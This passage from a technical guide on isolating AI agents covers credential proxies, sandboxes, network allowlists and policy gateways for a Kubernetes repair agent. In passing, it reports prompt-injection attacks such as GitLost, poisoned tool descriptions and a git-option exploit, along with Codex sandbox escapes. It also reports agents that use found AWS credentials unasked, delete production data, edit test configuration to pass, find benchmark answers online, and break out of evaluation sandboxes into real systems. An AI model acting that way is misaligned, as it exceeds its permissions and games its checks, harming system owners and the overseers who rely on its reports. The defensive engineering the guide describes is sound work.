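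This setup can fail in two ways. First, if the constrained check fails, the API server falls back to checking the older permission, so a forgotten rule from before the upgrade that still grants it removes the limit. Second, impersonation replaces the requester's identity before the later checks run, so an admission policy that matches the tool server's name, like the one above, would presumably miss requests made in the engineer's name. The policy should also cover the impersonated users, or apply to everyone in the namespace.

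The user's permissions often do little to limit the agent. An alert at night can start a repair without any user, and a senior engineer may have permission to do almost anything. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, points out that an attacker can wait for a task from a highly privileged user. The agent's own role therefore has to be narrow enough to limit what it can do in these cases.

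### Adding the credential outside the sandbox

An agent that never holds a credential cannot leak it. A proxy makes this possible for services that the agent's code has to call directly, such as a code host. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes one that works as follows:

1. Code in the sandbox sends an ordinary request to the code host, without a password or token.
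2. The platform routes the request to a proxy on the same machine but outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy identifies the sandbox and looks up its rules. It may refuse the request, for example because it would change something and the sandbox may only read.
4. If the rules allow the request, the proxy adds the token and forwards it.
5. The response returns to the sandbox through the proxy.

Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt each request before it can add a token. Cloudflare gives each sandbox its own certificate authority that the sandbox trusts, and keeps the private key outside the sandbox. The proxy can therefore read all of the sandbox's web traffic, and an attacker who takes over the proxy gets both the traffic and the tokens.

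Cloudflare compares the proxy it sells with two alternatives. A plain token in the sandbox is simple, but the agent can expose it. An identity token that the agent trades for short-lived access is safer, but many services do not accept one. A proxy works with any service that takes a token over the web, and it can enforce limits that the service lacks.

Other designs differ in where they keep credentials and which protocols they cover. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), a small helper container beside each agent holds the keys for the model provider, GitHub and Google Cloud. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the agent writes a named placeholder where the secret would go, and the gateway fills in the secret only after authorizing the call, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no secret to send. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) also covers SSH, the usual protocol for running commands on remote machines,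 by having a local broker perform the SSH action itself.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested such a boundary in a product of their own company, Corvic. They ran code in its sandbox to try to find or misuse the credential. A call to GitHub succeeded although the code contained no token. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables held a secret, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed. Three websites that repeat whatever they receive showed no token, and a request to an unrelated service failed because it was not authenticated. All 16 probes gave the result they had specified beforehand.

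The vendor's sixteen probes are a functional check, as the researchers say. They did not cover redirects, which might carry a token to another site, or cases where an attacker controls the approved destination. They also showed that one connection did not work, because Corvic's system put the key for an economic data service in a header, where the service does not read it. Nothing leaked, but every call to that service would have failed until someone corrected the setting.

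While an attack lasts, a hijacked agent can still do whatever the proxy allows, but it cannot take the token and use it later from another machine. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score eight threats before and after adding the boundary, on a scale up to 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for an over-privileged connection fell only from 20 to 15. If a token carries permission to delete checkout, an agent can still delete it through a proxy that adds the token, so the proxy or gateway has to check the operation in each call as well as its destination.

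### Inherited sessions, forgotten tokens and growing roles

A carefully restricted role does not limit the agent if it can find a stronger credential. On a developer's laptop it usually can, because the developer has already signed in to the cloud provider, the code host and perhaps the cluster. Smith (2026), in *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, describes an engineer who was doing design work with an agent. The agent looked for details of the company's AWS environment, found that the engineer was signed in, and began running AWS commands without being asked. A gateway blocked them. The story comes from HYPR, which was launching that gateway as a product, but the PocketOS case shows the same behavior without a vendor's involvement.

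Removing secrets from the environment before the agent starts takes little work. Goel's agent exposed secrets from its environment in every run until Goel removed them from the environment. After that, it exposed none and still finished every task. On a laptop, this means running the agent under a separate user account or in a container, without access to the developer's home directory. Unsetting a few variables is not enough, because a signed-in session also leaves credentials in files on the disk.

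A tool server moves the credential away from the agent, but often into another plain file, which the agent may be able to read if it is on the same laptop. *Caging the Agents* describes an audit of a company's agents that found credentials in shell start-up scripts, in project settings files, and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read. Ganesan cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 still worked. Ganesan also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

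Attackers know about these files. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a popular programming package, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, according to Ganesan. They partly relied on telling AI tools already installed there to search for secrets. That same year, an agent read a malicious issue posted in a public GitHub repository, then copied the contents of private repositories into a public pull request. It had access to them because one token covered every repository its user could reach. A proxy that kept the token secret would have prevented the leak only if it also restricted which repositories the agent could use.

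Roles tend to grow because only missing permissions interrupt anyone's work. An engineer who adds a permission during an outage has little reason to remove it afterwards. The Kubernetes guide calls periodic review vital because, if a role remains attached to a deleted user, anyone who can create a new user with the same name inherits the role. Agents that teams create for one project and then delete could leave many such roles behind. Keeping roles in a repository, where every change needs a review, at least makes the growth visible.

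### What narrow permissions cost

There are good measurements of how restrictions on an agent's own machine affect its performance, but not of how restricted cluster roles do. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, first as administrators with an open network, then under a strict policy that allowed only listed websites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Every agent's success rate fell under the strict policy, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

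Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible because they required something the policy forbade. On the other 82, average success still fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Agents rarely gave up early; more often, they ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. On two tasks the researchers examined closely, 97% of the extra cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling tools from source because the normal download was blocked.

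The policy lowered success mainly on the 32 tasks that needed a different solution from the benchmark's reference solution, where it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks where the reference solution still worked, success hardly changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. A team can check its own permissions by having an engineer try the usual steps for repairing checkout under the new role. If they work, the agent will probably succeed almost as often as before.

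The agents also didn't know about the restrictions until they ran into them, which probably added to the wasted effort. Telling an agent what it may do, and naming the permitted route when refusing a request, should prevent some of this waste, though Davidovich and colleagues did not test this.

A narrower role can still grant far more permissions than one task needs. Noyan compared permissions set by job role with permissions chosen for each task, using 600 invented office tasks and 15 permissions weighted by risk. Limiting an agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure, compared with granting everything. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted what it needed raised this to 84.4%. However, 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they required, which exceeded the 10% limit Noyan had set in advance. The exposure figures also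 count the removal of needed permissions as an improvement.

Another weakness of choosing permissions for each task is that an attacker who can influence the task description can influence the permissions. The approach is therefore better suited to tasks written by a trusted person than to tasks from a public issue tracker. A fixed role is still useful as an upper limit on permissions in both cases.

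A team comparing products or designs should measure both how much unneeded privilege each one leaves open and how much harmless work it blocks, because a strict-looking one may block a lot of work for little extra protection. *Ajar* (2026) measured both for several defenses, counting how many of 97 harmless tasks each one kept an agent from finishing. Two defenses that left almost the same amount of unneeded privilege open differed by 37 percentage points in the share of tasks completed.

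Some upkeep is unavoidable. In Noyan's test, the missing permissions were spread almost evenly over twelve of the fifteen, so no single extra grant would have fixed the problem. Adding each one to the standing role after a complaint would gradually rebuild the broad role that the inventory was meant to replace. Many companies already use just-in-time access for their staff instead, which grants a permission on request, after approval, and withdraws it after a set time. With the same arrangement, the checkout agent could respond to a blocked repair by requesting one more permission for an hour.

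## Building the sandbox where the agent writes and tests

Most of the checkout repair consists of reading, editing, building and testing code, which the agent can do freely in a sandbox without any permissions on the cluster. The sandbox must contain enough for the agent to check whether a fix works, but nothing that would let a mistake or an injected instruction reach production.

### What goes in and what stays out

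For the checkout repair, the sandbox should contain:

- checkout's source code, at the version that production runs
- the compiler, libraries and test tools, in the same versions as in the build pipeline
- invented customers and orders
- a running copy of checkout, its own small store of logs and metrics, and a stand-in for the payment service that can respond slowly on demand

The sandbox needs a slow stand-in for the payment service because the fault appears only when payment calls are slow. If the stand-in always responded at once, the broken and repaired checkouts would behave the same. The test orders should be invented because a copy of the customer database would be as sensitive in the sandbox as in production.

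The sandbox holds no production credentials and has no network route to the production API server. Podala Narasimha puts sandboxes in a namespace where no identity has a role, and recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a reused one can carry an injected instruction into the next person's work. Calls to outside services can go through a proxy that adds credentials.

The key for the model provider also belongs outside the sandbox. *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes how METR, which evaluates AI models, does this. A trusted process outside the sandbox runs the agent loop and calls the model, and only the agent's commands run inside.

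The agent can change anything in its sandbox, including the tests, so a passing test there is weak evidence that its change works. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox service at Amazon that tests each change outside the agent's sandbox. The service extracts the agent's edits as a patch, applies the patch in a fresh sandbox and restores the official tests there. It drops any test-configuration files from the patch, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. Before an agent starts a task, the service confirms that a known good fix passes the tests and that an empty change fails them. For two tasks, the empty change passed. The shop can do the same check by running its slow-payment test against the old checkout, where it has to fail. Its build pipeline can serve as the fresh environment if the agent cannot edit the pipeline's tests without review.

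### Four kinds of isolation

A program opens files and sends data by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The common ways to isolate an agent's code differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls.

With operating-system restrictions, the code runs as an ordinary process on the developer's machine, but the kernel blocks certain calls, such as writes outside the project folder. An ordinary container gives the code its own view of files, processes and network, but all containers on a machine share its kernel. gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the machine's kernel. A lightweight virtual machine, such as one created by Kata Containers or Firecracker, has its own complete kernel.

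| Method | What a fault exposes | Speed | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Whatever the developer's account can reach, including signed-in sessions | Almost no delay | Little, apart from prompt updates |
| Ordinary container | The machine and its other containers, through one flaw in the shared kernel | A second or two to start in a cluster | Little, since Kubernetes runs containers anyway |
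| gVisor | The machine, but only after a way through gVisor's kernel as well | Slower for programs that make many system calls | Some software and network tools need changes |
| Lightweight virtual machine | The machine, after a flaw in the virtualization layer | More memory each, but a fast start from a snapshot | Suitable hardware, guest kernels and images |

Virtual machines can start quickly, despite their reputation, if the system restores them from a saved snapshot. In a test by Yan and colleagues, CubeSandbox, which does this, had a small virtual machine ready in 0.08 seconds, while two container-based systems took 1.45 and 2.18 seconds for somewhat larger sandboxes. However, CubeSandbox never delivered all the sandboxes when 10,000 were requested at once. The researchers warn that they may have misconfigured it.

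The upkeep of virtual machines is easy to underestimate. METR runs its strictest sandboxes in virtual machines without a network card, and warns task designers in its documentation that a server in such a machine must listen on particular addresses and that nothing synchronizes the clock. gVisor avoids some of this work. According to IT Brief Australia, Google says that using gVisor instead of a full guest system for each sandbox cut the cost per agent by more than 30% in its own tests.

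Many coding agents come with a built-in sandbox that relies on operating-system restrictions. This is convenient, but flaws in the sandbox are serious because the developer's credentials are on the same machine. *Codex Sandbox Escapes Show Why Agent Guardrails Can't Live Inside the Agent* (Smith, 2026) reports two flaws in the sandbox of OpenAI's Codex. Each let a malicious repository run code on the developer's machine without an approval prompt, one of them even in read-only mode. In both cases, part of the enforcement ran inside what it was supposed to restrict. A researcher reported the flaws on 12 August 2026, and OpenAI fixed both within eight days. In July, other researchers had found weaknesses in four coding tools, including Codex, in which the agent stayed in its sandbox but wrote files that trusted programs then picked up.

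A boundary outside the agent's own software helps against flaws like the one in Codex. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, describes a prototype for a personal computer that runs the whole agent in a virtual machine, with a launcher of about 100 lines and a proxy that allows only a short list of websites. Winninger did not test how well it contains an agent. An outer boundary also doesn't protect a developer who copies files out of the sandbox and opens them with trusted tools, so those files need the same caution as files from a stranger.

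The choice depends mostly on who can influence what the agent reads. The checkout agent reads delivery notes that any customer can write, so gVisor or a virtual machine seems justified. An ordinary container may be enough for an agent that works only on a team's own code, on a machine without credentials. In either case, the team should first run its full test suite once under the chosen method, so that an agent doesn't waste hours on a failure caused by the sandbox.

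### Agent Sandbox on Kubernetes

Kubernetes was built to run many identical copies of a service, whereas an agent needs one workspace with its own disk and name, which may sit idle for hours. A team can assemble this from existing Kubernetes objects, but Kubernetes (2026) calls that an "operational nightmare" at scale. The Agent Sandbox project, which Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced in November 2025 as an official Kubernetes subproject, adds objects for the purpose. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes four:

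- A Sandbox is a single pod with a fixed name and storage that survives restarts. The controller can pause it, resume it and delete it at a set time.
- A SandboxTemplate holds the settings for one type of sandbox.
- A SandboxWarmPool keeps a number of pods running and ready.
- A SandboxClaim requests one sandbox. The controller hands over a pod from the pool and starts a replacement.

A template for the checkout repair could look like this:

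```yaml
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxTemplate
metadata:
  name: checkout-repair
  namespace: agent-sandboxes
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      securityContext:
        runAsNonRoot: true
      containers:
      - name: workspace
        image: registry.example/checkout-dev@sha256:<digest>
        resources:
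          limits: {cpu: "2", memory: 8Gi}
        securityContext:
          capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
```

The line "runtimeClassName: gvisor" provides most of the isolation. Agent Sandbox manages sandboxes but relies on the runtime specified for the pod to isolate them, and the shortest example in its documentation doesn't specify one. Kubernetes has no default for this setting, as METR points out, so a pod that omits it uses the machine's usual runtime, which on most clusters makes the "Sandbox" an ordinary container.

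Google's managed version closes this gap with admission policies, according to Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox*. A core policy, which customers cannot change, requires gVisor and forbids access to the host machine's network and files. A second policy requires a non-root user and resource limits, and forbids extra privileges. Customers can edit or delete this second policy, and some will have to, because common networking add-ons need a privilege it blocks. On the managed version, the template also needs two more settings to place the pod on machines with gVisor.

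The managed version's default network policy is looser than it sounds. Google Cloud describes the posture elsewhere as "Default Deny", but the default blocks only internal destinations: private address ranges, the cluster's name service and the metadata server, which can hand out cloud credentials. It allows the whole public internet. Three things follow for the checkout repair:

- An agent under an attacker's influence could upload checkout's source code to any website.
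- The stand-in for the payment service has to run in the same pod as checkout, unless the template includes a network rule for it.
- If the production API server has a public address, the default may leave a route to it open.

The template can replace the default with a stricter policy, including one with no network access at all.

The Kubernetes project estimates that starting a pod takes about a second, a delay that a warm pool avoids by keeping pods ready in advance. Google Cloud reports that its service can hand out 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. Lovable, a platform on which users start more than 200,000 AI-generated projects a day, uses Google's service in production, according to InfoQ (2026). A pool helps a lot when that many users are waiting, but a team whose agent spends half an hour on one repair would hardly notice the saved second.

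### Sandman at Amazon

The most detailed measurements of sandboxes at scale come from reinforcement learning, in which a coding agent attempts many tasks, tests score each attempt, and training adjusts the model according to the scores. Amazon's Sandman, which supplies sandboxes for this training, created 3.13 million of them for 122 training runs between 3 and 17 October 2026. It later ran 11,858 at once, though these were very small.

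Yan and colleagues compared Sandman with Agent Sandbox in a burst of 10,000 requests. Sandman delivered every sandbox in 308 seconds. Agent Sandbox with its default client delivered only 1,124 and left 2,570 pods running when the client exited. After the researchers added pacing and retries and spread the sandboxes evenly across machines, it delivered all 10,000 in 547 seconds. Sandman's lead is less certain than it looks, because the team had tuned its own system more and ran most configurations only once, and the two systems' finishing times overlapped in repeated runs without network restrictions. For other teams, the more useful result is that pacing and retries enabled Agent Sandbox to deliver every sandbox.

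Some of the other measurements apply to much smaller operations:

- Creating a sandbox took a median of 17.4 seconds if the machine first had to download the image, and 4.1 seconds if it already had a copy.
- A warm pool cut the wait for a test sandbox from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds, but raised the processor time reserved for sandboxes to 2.46 times the original amount. The researchers could not show that training then ran faster at a steady pace.
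- In sampled runs, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lives waiting for the model's next action.

A team that wants faster sandboxes should therefore keep images on the machines before it pays for a pool.

Abandoned sandboxes were a recurring problem. If a program requests a sandbox and then stops waiting for it, the cluster may create it anyway, with nothing left to delete it. In one stress test, 5,904 pods remained until the final clean-up. Sandman now tracks each request after the caller has gone and deletes any sandbox created late.

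Bursts of requests can also disrupt everyone else on the cluster. One evaluation that sent requests without pacing overloaded admission control for other jobs at Amazon. On the shop's production cluster, the same overload could block the deployment of a fix. This is a good reason to put sandboxes on a separate cluster, which also makes it easier to cut the route to the production API server.

Sandman runs model-written code as root in ordinary containers that share the machine's kernel. The team says virtual machines would have required either whole physical servers or nested virtualization, which means running virtual machines inside rented ones. It did not use gVisor because gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that Sandman uses to block outbound traffic, and the team had not measured how much gVisor would slow things down. The team did use nested virtualization to run CubeSandbox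 on the same type of machine for its comparison. Sandman filters packets inside each pod, apparently in part because its account on the shared cluster isn't allowed to create network policies. A team that controls its own cluster can set those policies outside the pod, which would let it use gVisor.

Sandman does not claim "protection against a malicious co-tenant". Its pods carry no cluster token, and its tasks come from curated collections of programming problems, so few outsiders can influence what the agent reads. An agent that reads production logs lacks the protection of curated input, so despite Sandman's scale, its choice is a poor model for the checkout repair.

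### Outbound rules by host name

The network is the most likely way for data to leave a sandbox. Standard Kubernetes network policies use IP addresses, but public services change theirs often, so a rule for a code host or package registry has to use its domain name. Cluster network software such as Cilium can enforce such rules. In an example from Kubernetes, two sandboxes have different identities, and only one may reach github.com. Cloning a repository from GitHub succeeds in that sandbox and fails in the other until a second policy gives the other sandbox access.

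A proxy outside the sandbox can filter traffic more precisely. Docker sends a sandbox's outbound traffic through a proxy on the developer's machine, where rules can also match an HTTP method and path to allow access to only part of a service. The developer can loosen these rules unless the company sets its own policy.

METR applies some of the strictest published rules for network access. In strict mode, a sandbox can reach only hosts whose exact names appear in the evaluation's settings. It can only fetch from those hosts, so an agent can clone a GitHub repository but cannot push changes to it. The proxy also refuses any name that resolves to a private address, because an allowed name could otherwise point to an internal machine.

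Using exact host names takes some work, because a download from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, can need two host names besides the obvious one. Even a request that only fetches a page can carry data out, because the sender chooses the address and can put a secret in it. The danger is probably small with a package registry, whose records an attacker cannot normally read, and larger with any site where outsiders run their own pages.

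An allowed host can also give the agent access to more than intended. According to ComplexDiscovery, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model found the answers to a benchmark on GitHub in 2026 because an overly permissive allowlist had left the site reachable.

### Installing packages

Almost every software project depends on packages from public registries, and installing them requires internet access. But anyone can publish to most registries, and a package may run its own code during installation. A sandbox without network access is safer, but the agent can't install new packages in it.

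| Arrangement | Advantage | Risk or cost |
|---|---|---|
| All packages in the image, no network | No route out | A repair that needs a new package has to wait |
| Internal proxy that fetches and stores packages | One place to check and record what comes in | The proxy connects to both sides, so a flaw in it opens the sandbox |
| Direct access to registries, downloads only | Little to maintain | Malicious packages, and data hidden in requests |

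An internal package proxy is a common compromise, but one failed at OpenAI in July 2026. SecurityBrief US reports that models in a test environment there could use the network only to install packages through such a proxy. They found a previously unknown flaw in it, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The proxy was JFrog's Artifactory, and JFrog has since fixed the flaw, according to Fortune (2026). The models were unreleased and were taking a test of hacking skill, so an agent repairing checkout is much less likely to attempt this. Still, the case shows that a package proxy is part of the sandbox's boundary. It needs to be updated promptly, and its network rules should let it reach only the package registries.

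For the checkout repair, the first arrangement in the table is enough, since limiting retries needs no new package. If another repair does need one, the agent can propose it in a pull request, and the pipeline can build a new image after review. Removing the network can change test results. Of 500 known good fixes that Yan and colleagues tested, 11 received a different verdict when outbound traffic was blocked. A team can find the affected tests in advance by running the suite once with the network off.

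### Checking isolation from inside

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during tests of hacking skill. The models were instructed to attack a simulated target, and the prompt said they had no internet access. But the test environment, which belonged to the testing firm Irregular, was connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. OpenAI (2026) then reported that its own models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration at Irregular, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Meta's had too. None of these models had to break out of the test environment to reach the internet.

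The open connection went unnoticed for months. The earliest incidents at Anthropic date from April, but the company found them only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the models usually strayed late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. Watching agents is therefore a slow way to find a hole in a sandbox, since nearly all of them may never use it. A program that tries to open a connection from inside the sandbox would probably have found the open connection on its first run.

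Checking labels and settings is no substitute for such an attempt. Yan and colleagues tested six running pods labelled as having outbound traffic blocked, and all six reached the internet. Only one modified version of the software installed the restriction that the label described. In another check, an unrelated pod on the cluster could run commands inside sandboxes with blocked outbound traffic, because inbound traffic was unrestricted. Sandman now applies the label only with the matching rules and requires a separate token for each sandbox. Together, the inbound and outbound rules raised the median sandbox creation time from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

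Before the checkout agent starts, a trusted program could make these attempts:

1. From the sandbox, connect to a public website by name, and then to a public IP address directly, in case the rules cover only names.
2. Connect to the production API server and to the cloud's metadata server.
3. Search environment variables and the usual files for tokens and keys.
4. From an unrelated pod, connect to the sandbox.
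5. Read the running pod's settings to confirm that it uses gVisor.
6. Use something that should work, such as the stand-in for the payment service. If that fails too, the other failures may only mean that the network is down.

If any result is wrong, the agent should not start. A later change to the cluster can reopen a route, so the check should run at the start of every session, with more thorough tests from time to time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and now calls for verification before every evaluation. The company's review also found other misconfigured sandboxes, though models had not used them to compromise anything outside. Before tests of hacking skill, Anthropic also wants the model to try to escape, under close supervision and without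 internet access. A shop probably doesn't need this escape test for an agent that repairs checkout.

Anthropic now recommends prompting a model with an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" rather than a statement that it has no access. The instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to have internet access, while a false statement gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Telling a coding agent that its database is a test copy carries the same risk if nobody has checked.

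## Choosing and building the intermediary

Once the checkout fix passes its tests in the sandbox, an intermediary outside the sandbox has to move it to production. The agent can submit a proposed file edit, a tool call, a description of the intended result, or a single file or network operation. Each type of request needs a different intermediary, and a team can use more than one.

### Pull requests and a GitOps controller

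In the simplest design, the agent can reach production only through the pull request described earlier. A person reviews and merges the edit, and the GitOps controller then applies it to the cluster.

The agent needs no cluster credential, and a team that uses GitOps already has every part of this setup. The agent does need a credential for the code host, which should allow very little. GitHub describes such limits for its Copilot cloud agent, which can push to only one branch. It cannot mark its pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it, and the person who requested the work cannot approve it either. By default, build workflows don't start until someone with write access has reviewed the code and pressed a button. This blocks the route Goel warned about, in which an agent triggers a pipeline that holds production credentials, but a team can turn this default off.

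GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents inside GitHub's build system, adds an automatic filter. As GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains, the agent reads the repository through one tool server and sends proposed changes to another, which only stores them. After the agent exits, a series of fixed checks drops any kinds of change that the workflow's author did not allow, limits the number of changes (to three pull requests per run, for example), and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses. Only changes that pass take effect. Because the agent has already exited, it cannot respond to a refusal by trying another route.

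Filtering what an agent writes does not make up for a credential that lets it read too much. *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a guide from the vendor Aident, reports that the security firm Noma Security disclosed an attack called GitLost in July 2026. A public issue steered a workflow that could read private repositories and post public comments. Posting a comment was allowed, so the most important safeguard was the scope of the read token.

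Pull requests are slow in an emergency, because a person has to review and merge each one. They also work poorly for some repairs, such as restarts. A restart doesn't change anything the manifest describes, so the agent would have to commit an artificial edit, such as a new timestamp, to trigger one. The agent still needs another way to read logs. Podala Narasimha concedes that if a prompt-injected agent proposes a subtly harmful edit, only a good review can stop it.

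### A gateway and tool servers

With a gateway, the agent can also request operations on the running system. Podala Narasimha follows a restart of checkout through this design. Adapted to the shop, the steps are:

1. An alert reports that checkout is failing, and the agent receives the task.
2. The agent asks for recent logs and metrics. The gateway confirms the agent's identity, finds that it may read checkout's telemetry, and passes the call to a tool server. (In the original, a separate agent reads the logs and passes on a summary.)
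3. The agent calls the restart tool and names checkout as the target. The gateway sends the agent's identity, the requester, the tool and its arguments to a policy engine, a program that compares requests with written rules.
4. The rules allow a restart in production only with approval, so the gateway holds the call.
5. The on-call engineer approves this exact call. The gateway forwards it with a token that names both the engineer and the agent.
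6. The tool server, which holds the cluster credential, edits the deployment in a way that makes Kubernetes replace the running copies.
7. The API server applies RBAC and admission policy to that edit.
8. Every step, from the alert to the API server's own record, appears in a single trace.

The policy only checks whether a restart is allowed, so it can permit an unwise one. In the shop's case, a restart would help only briefly, and the lasting fix still has to go through a pull request. Podala Narasimha recommends offering a pull request as an alternative to every tool that acts directly, so that most repairs are reviewed and leave a history.

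#### Why the arguments matter more than the tool's name

A gateway rule that goes only by the tool's name has the same gap as RBAC, because allowing "scale" also allows scaling to zero. The policy therefore has to examine the arguments. For the shop, it could look like this in Rego, the language of the open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent:

```rego
package shop.agent

default decision := "deny"

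decision := "allow" if {
  input.tool == "read_logs"
  input.args.service in {"checkout", "payment"}
}

decision := "ask" if {
  input.tool == "restart"
  input.args.service == "checkout"
}

decision := "ask" if {
  input.tool == "scale"
  input.args.service == "checkout"
  input.args.copies >= 2
  input.args.copies <= 6
}
```

Here "ask" means that a person has to approve. Anything the rules don't mention gets the answer "deny".

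The last rule states a permitted range, which is safer than forbidding zero. Rego treats the number 0 and the text "0" as different values. The sample policy in Podala Narasimha's paper forbids only the number 0, so a call containing the text "0" would reach the approval step, and a lenient tool server might then convert it to zero. The sample also refuses every restart outside production, although the paper's permissions table makes restarts automatic in development.

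Such slips are easy to miss when reading a policy. AWS uses a more restricted language, Cedar, in its gateway product so that a program can analyse the rules mathematically. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples of what the analysis finds. One rule requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once, so it never allows anything. Another applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, so it allows everything. In a third example, adding a condition to an exception looks stricter but lets through an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule would have blocked. The analysis cannot detect a rule that is consistent but wrong for the business, such as one that sets a minimum of zero copies.

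Checking a tool's arguments works only if they determine what the tool will do. The check fails for a tool called "run command", because its argument can be an entire program. Even commands that look harmless can have dangerous options. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes an attack on a coding agent that could run "git show" without approval. This command normally displays a past change, but one of its options writes to a file. The attacker used that option to overwrite the project's Git settings, and the next routine command ran the attacker's program.

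OpenAI's rules for its own coding agent have the same difficulty on a cluster. Its published configuration (OpenAI, 2026) lets the agent inspect a cluster when debugging with kubectl, the standard command-line tool for Kubernetes. The agent can run "kubectl get", "kubectl describe" and "kubectl logs" outside the sandbox without approval. Because the rules match the first words of a command, they also allow a "kubectl get" command that fetches a secret. That command will succeed if the developer whose credentials kubectl uses has permission to read the secret. A tool server for the shop should therefore offer specific operations such as "read checkout's logs" rather than general commands.

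#### Why the API server should repeat the check

The gateway can refuse a call early, and it has information that the API server lacks, such as who made the request and what happened earlier in the session. But if someone steals a tool server's token and calls the API server directly, the call bypasses the gateway's rules, while an admission policy still applies.

Repeating the check at the API server also protects against mistakes made after a request leaves the gateway. The gateway receives a request to restart checkout, while the API server receives the edit that the tool server actually makes. RBAC cannot allow only restarts, so the tool server has permission to edit the whole deployment, and a bug or an intruder could change the program that checkout runs. An admission policy can compare the old and new versions of the deployment and require that the containers stay the same.

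Podala Narasimha illustrates the combined effect with an attacker who uses a log line to tell any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling checkout to zero. If the agent obeys, the gateway refuses the call, or the admission policy does if the gateway is misconfigured. This analysis is untested and depends on the two sets of rules staying consistent. Podala Narasimha lists drift between them as a remaining risk. A team should write the limits down once and test both the gateway and the admission policy against them.

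#### Pinning and reviewing tool descriptions

Every tool comes with a description and a list of its arguments, which the model reads to decide when and how to call it. A description can therefore contain a prompt injection. Suppose the shop connects its agent to an outside company's server for performance reports. Months after the shop approved the server, and without any change to the shop's own code, a tool's description is replaced with one that contains an instruction to read a configuration secret first and include it in the request.

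To prevent this, Podala Narasimha's gateway stores a hash of each tool's description and arguments when a person approves the tool. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. If it changes, the gateway blocks the server until someone has reviewed it again. The gateway also rejects tools with names that are easy to confuse with existing ones, since a model might call the wrong one.

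Pinning a tool's description is useless if nobody reviewed the first version, and it doesn't cover the program behind the description. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a team can read the code of a locally installed tool and lock its version, while a tool hosted by someone else can change its behavior at any time. Anthropic suggests trying hosted tools on invented data first. The shop's own tool servers are safer in this respect, because their descriptions and code can go through the same review.

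#### Keeping the gateway out of the agent's process

Some governance software runs its policy checks in the same process as the agent, so an attacker who takes over the process may also be able to take over the checks. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentKernel* that this boundary is too weak, and cite Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose documentation acknowledges the limitation.

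Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested a checker that runs as a separate process. The test skipped the model and sent 280 harmful tool calls straight to the checker, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The checker blocked 98.9% of them, all but about three, and refused no harmless calls in its default configuration. Fokou designed both the system and the attacks, so an independent attacker might do better.

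### A broker that tests an intention against the live system

A call can satisfy every written rule and still be wrong at that moment. Deleting an idle server is fine unless another service has quietly come to depend on it. He and Yu (2026), in *OpenKedge*, propose a broker that considers the current state of the system before each change:

1. The agent submits a statement of intent, such as "shut down this server, because nothing uses it".
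2. The broker looks up the current state, including which services depend on the server and how much traffic it handles.
3. A policy engine approves the proposal, rejects it or refers it to a person.
4. For an approved proposal, the broker writes a contract that names one action, one resource and an expiry time.
5. The cloud provider issues a temporary credential limited to that contract, and the change goes ahead with it.
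6. The broker links the proposal, the evidence, the decision and the result in a log that makes later alterations detectable.

This addresses a weakness of both the gateway and RBAC, which can approve a well-formed request from an agent with a false belief. The agent at PocketOS assumed its deletion would affect only staging. A broker that looked up what was using the volume would probably have found the production database. For checkout, the broker could refuse to remove copies during a sale, or to allow a restart while another deployment was under way.

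The broker also settles conflicts between people and agents that want to change the same thing. Each proposal gets a priority:

priority = α × authority + β × trust

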